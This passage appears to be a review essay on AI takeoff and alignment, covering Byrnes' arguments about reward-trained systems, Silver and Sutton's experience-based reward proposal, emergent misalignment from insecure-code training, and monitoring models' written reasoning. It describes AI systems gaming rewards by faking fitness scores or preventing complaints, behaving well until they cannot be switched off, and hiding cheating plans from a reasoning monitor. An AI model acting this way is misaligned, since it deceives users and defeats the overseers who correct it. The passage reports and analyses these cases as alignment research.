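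The brain is good evidence that a far more efficient algorithm is possible, but weak evidence that the last steps towards it would be quick. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in sudden breakthroughs, although some useful inventions, such as wheeled suitcases, took surprisingly long to appear. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the usual arguments for gradual progress apply to other kinds of AI as well as language models. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be, but engineers often discover bottlenecks only when they try to build something.

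His scenario also depends on human culture more than it first appears. He accepts that a new superintelligence might know nothing about cryptocurrency until it spent a day reading about it. It could become an expert that quickly only because people had already written the material, and without that material it would have to do much of the research itself.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) expects a less abrupt change. He argues that laboratories won't risk a new approach while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, the laboratories would try alternatives they already knew about, and progress would probably continue from the same point at the same rate.

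He doesn't think the need for a new approach guarantees a long wait, either. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for guessing how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. If the last big discovery was *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

*t* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Because that was nine years ago, the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within the next three years. But if AI needed something as fundamental as the multi-layer neural network, which Alexander dates to 1967, the chance would take about 20 years to reach 25%.

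### Would a system trained only by reward care about people?

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that today's language models are fairly safe because they imitate people. A model writes a sentence mostly because a person might have written it in similar circumstances. It also learns human concepts, such as promises and harm, and human habits, such as kindness, from the text. A system trained only by reward acts on plans that its rewards have favoured. It will have those human habits only if its designers find a way to reward them.

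Byrnes illustrates the importance of imitation with some partly invented numbers. Suppose a model's chance of writing a correct proof is 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after reinforcement learning. That chance has doubled about 164 times, about 156 of them during pretraining. This comparison overstates the importance of imitation a little, because many of the doublings in pretraining come from learning to write anything intelligible. Reinforcement learning produces the last eight doublings, which make the model more reliable, but it could also teach the model to cheat. Byrnes suspects that training models to get the right answer by any means has made them lie and cheat more.

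Byrnes argues that a reward-trained AI could study people closely, whether out of curiosity or to predict them, and understand exactly what they valued without valuing any of it. He gives the example of a man queuing for ice cream. An observer learns that the man wants ice cream and that queuing is how to get it, but this gives the observer a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. With language models, it is easy to confuse understanding values with holding them, because pretraining turns what a model has read directly into how it behaves.

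In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes applies this to Silver and Sutton's proposal to let users' feedback adjust a reward made from measurements, like the fitness assistant's reward for sleep and exercise. Byrnes objects that every possible combination of measurements rewards something bad. The assistant could force its user to exercise, or attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. In the earlier example, honest plans earned between 6.4 and 8.0. If the assistant faked a score of 10 for both sleep and exercise, it would earn 10 with any weights that add up to 1, so adjusting the weights wouldn't help. If complaints reduced the reward, the assistant could earn more by preventing them.

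Silver and Sutton say a system that learns from experience could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behavior. They say people could also correct a wrong reward step by step, for example before a system rewarded for making paper clips used up the Earth's resources. They expect the need for physical experiments to slow AI progress, since nobody can complete a drug trial overnight. But they acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

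Developers now fix such problems by trial and error, and Byrnes expects that to keep working for some time. It fails once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't address that case. Their third point, that AI's improvement is slowed by having to wait for real-world results, is better. But this slows it much less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, and AI research is largely programming.

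Rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger by giving the assistant less reason to seize power. But the assistant would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Nobody knows how to write a better reward as code, but Byrnes thinks one probably exists, because something in the human brain makes most people care about each other.

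### The bad habits in human text

Human writing also contains many lies, threats and attempts at manipulation. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

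OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of activity inside the model that strongly affected this behaviour. In ordinary training text, the pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. The model had apparently learned from human text how villains talk, and narrow training on bad code was enough to make it behave like one. The researchers also found that a small amount of training on good examples largely reversed the change. So human text contains both good and bad characters for a model to imitate, and later training affects which ones it imitates.

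### Reading an AI's reasoning

Because language models learned from human writing, they can reason in words that people can read. In March 2025 OpenAI reported using one model to catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, which sometimes included a plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised the cheating model for such thoughts, it learned to hide them and often kept cheating. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

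Reward alone doesn't train a system to keep its reasoning readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

A system that learned without human culture might still share some of our concepts. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts, including king safety, inside AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero and taught some of them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero had a reason to learn about king safety because any strong chess player needs to know whether the king is safe. A system trained only by reward would have the same kind of reason to learn what honesty is if it dealt with people, but it would have a reason to be honest only when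 honesty increased its reward.
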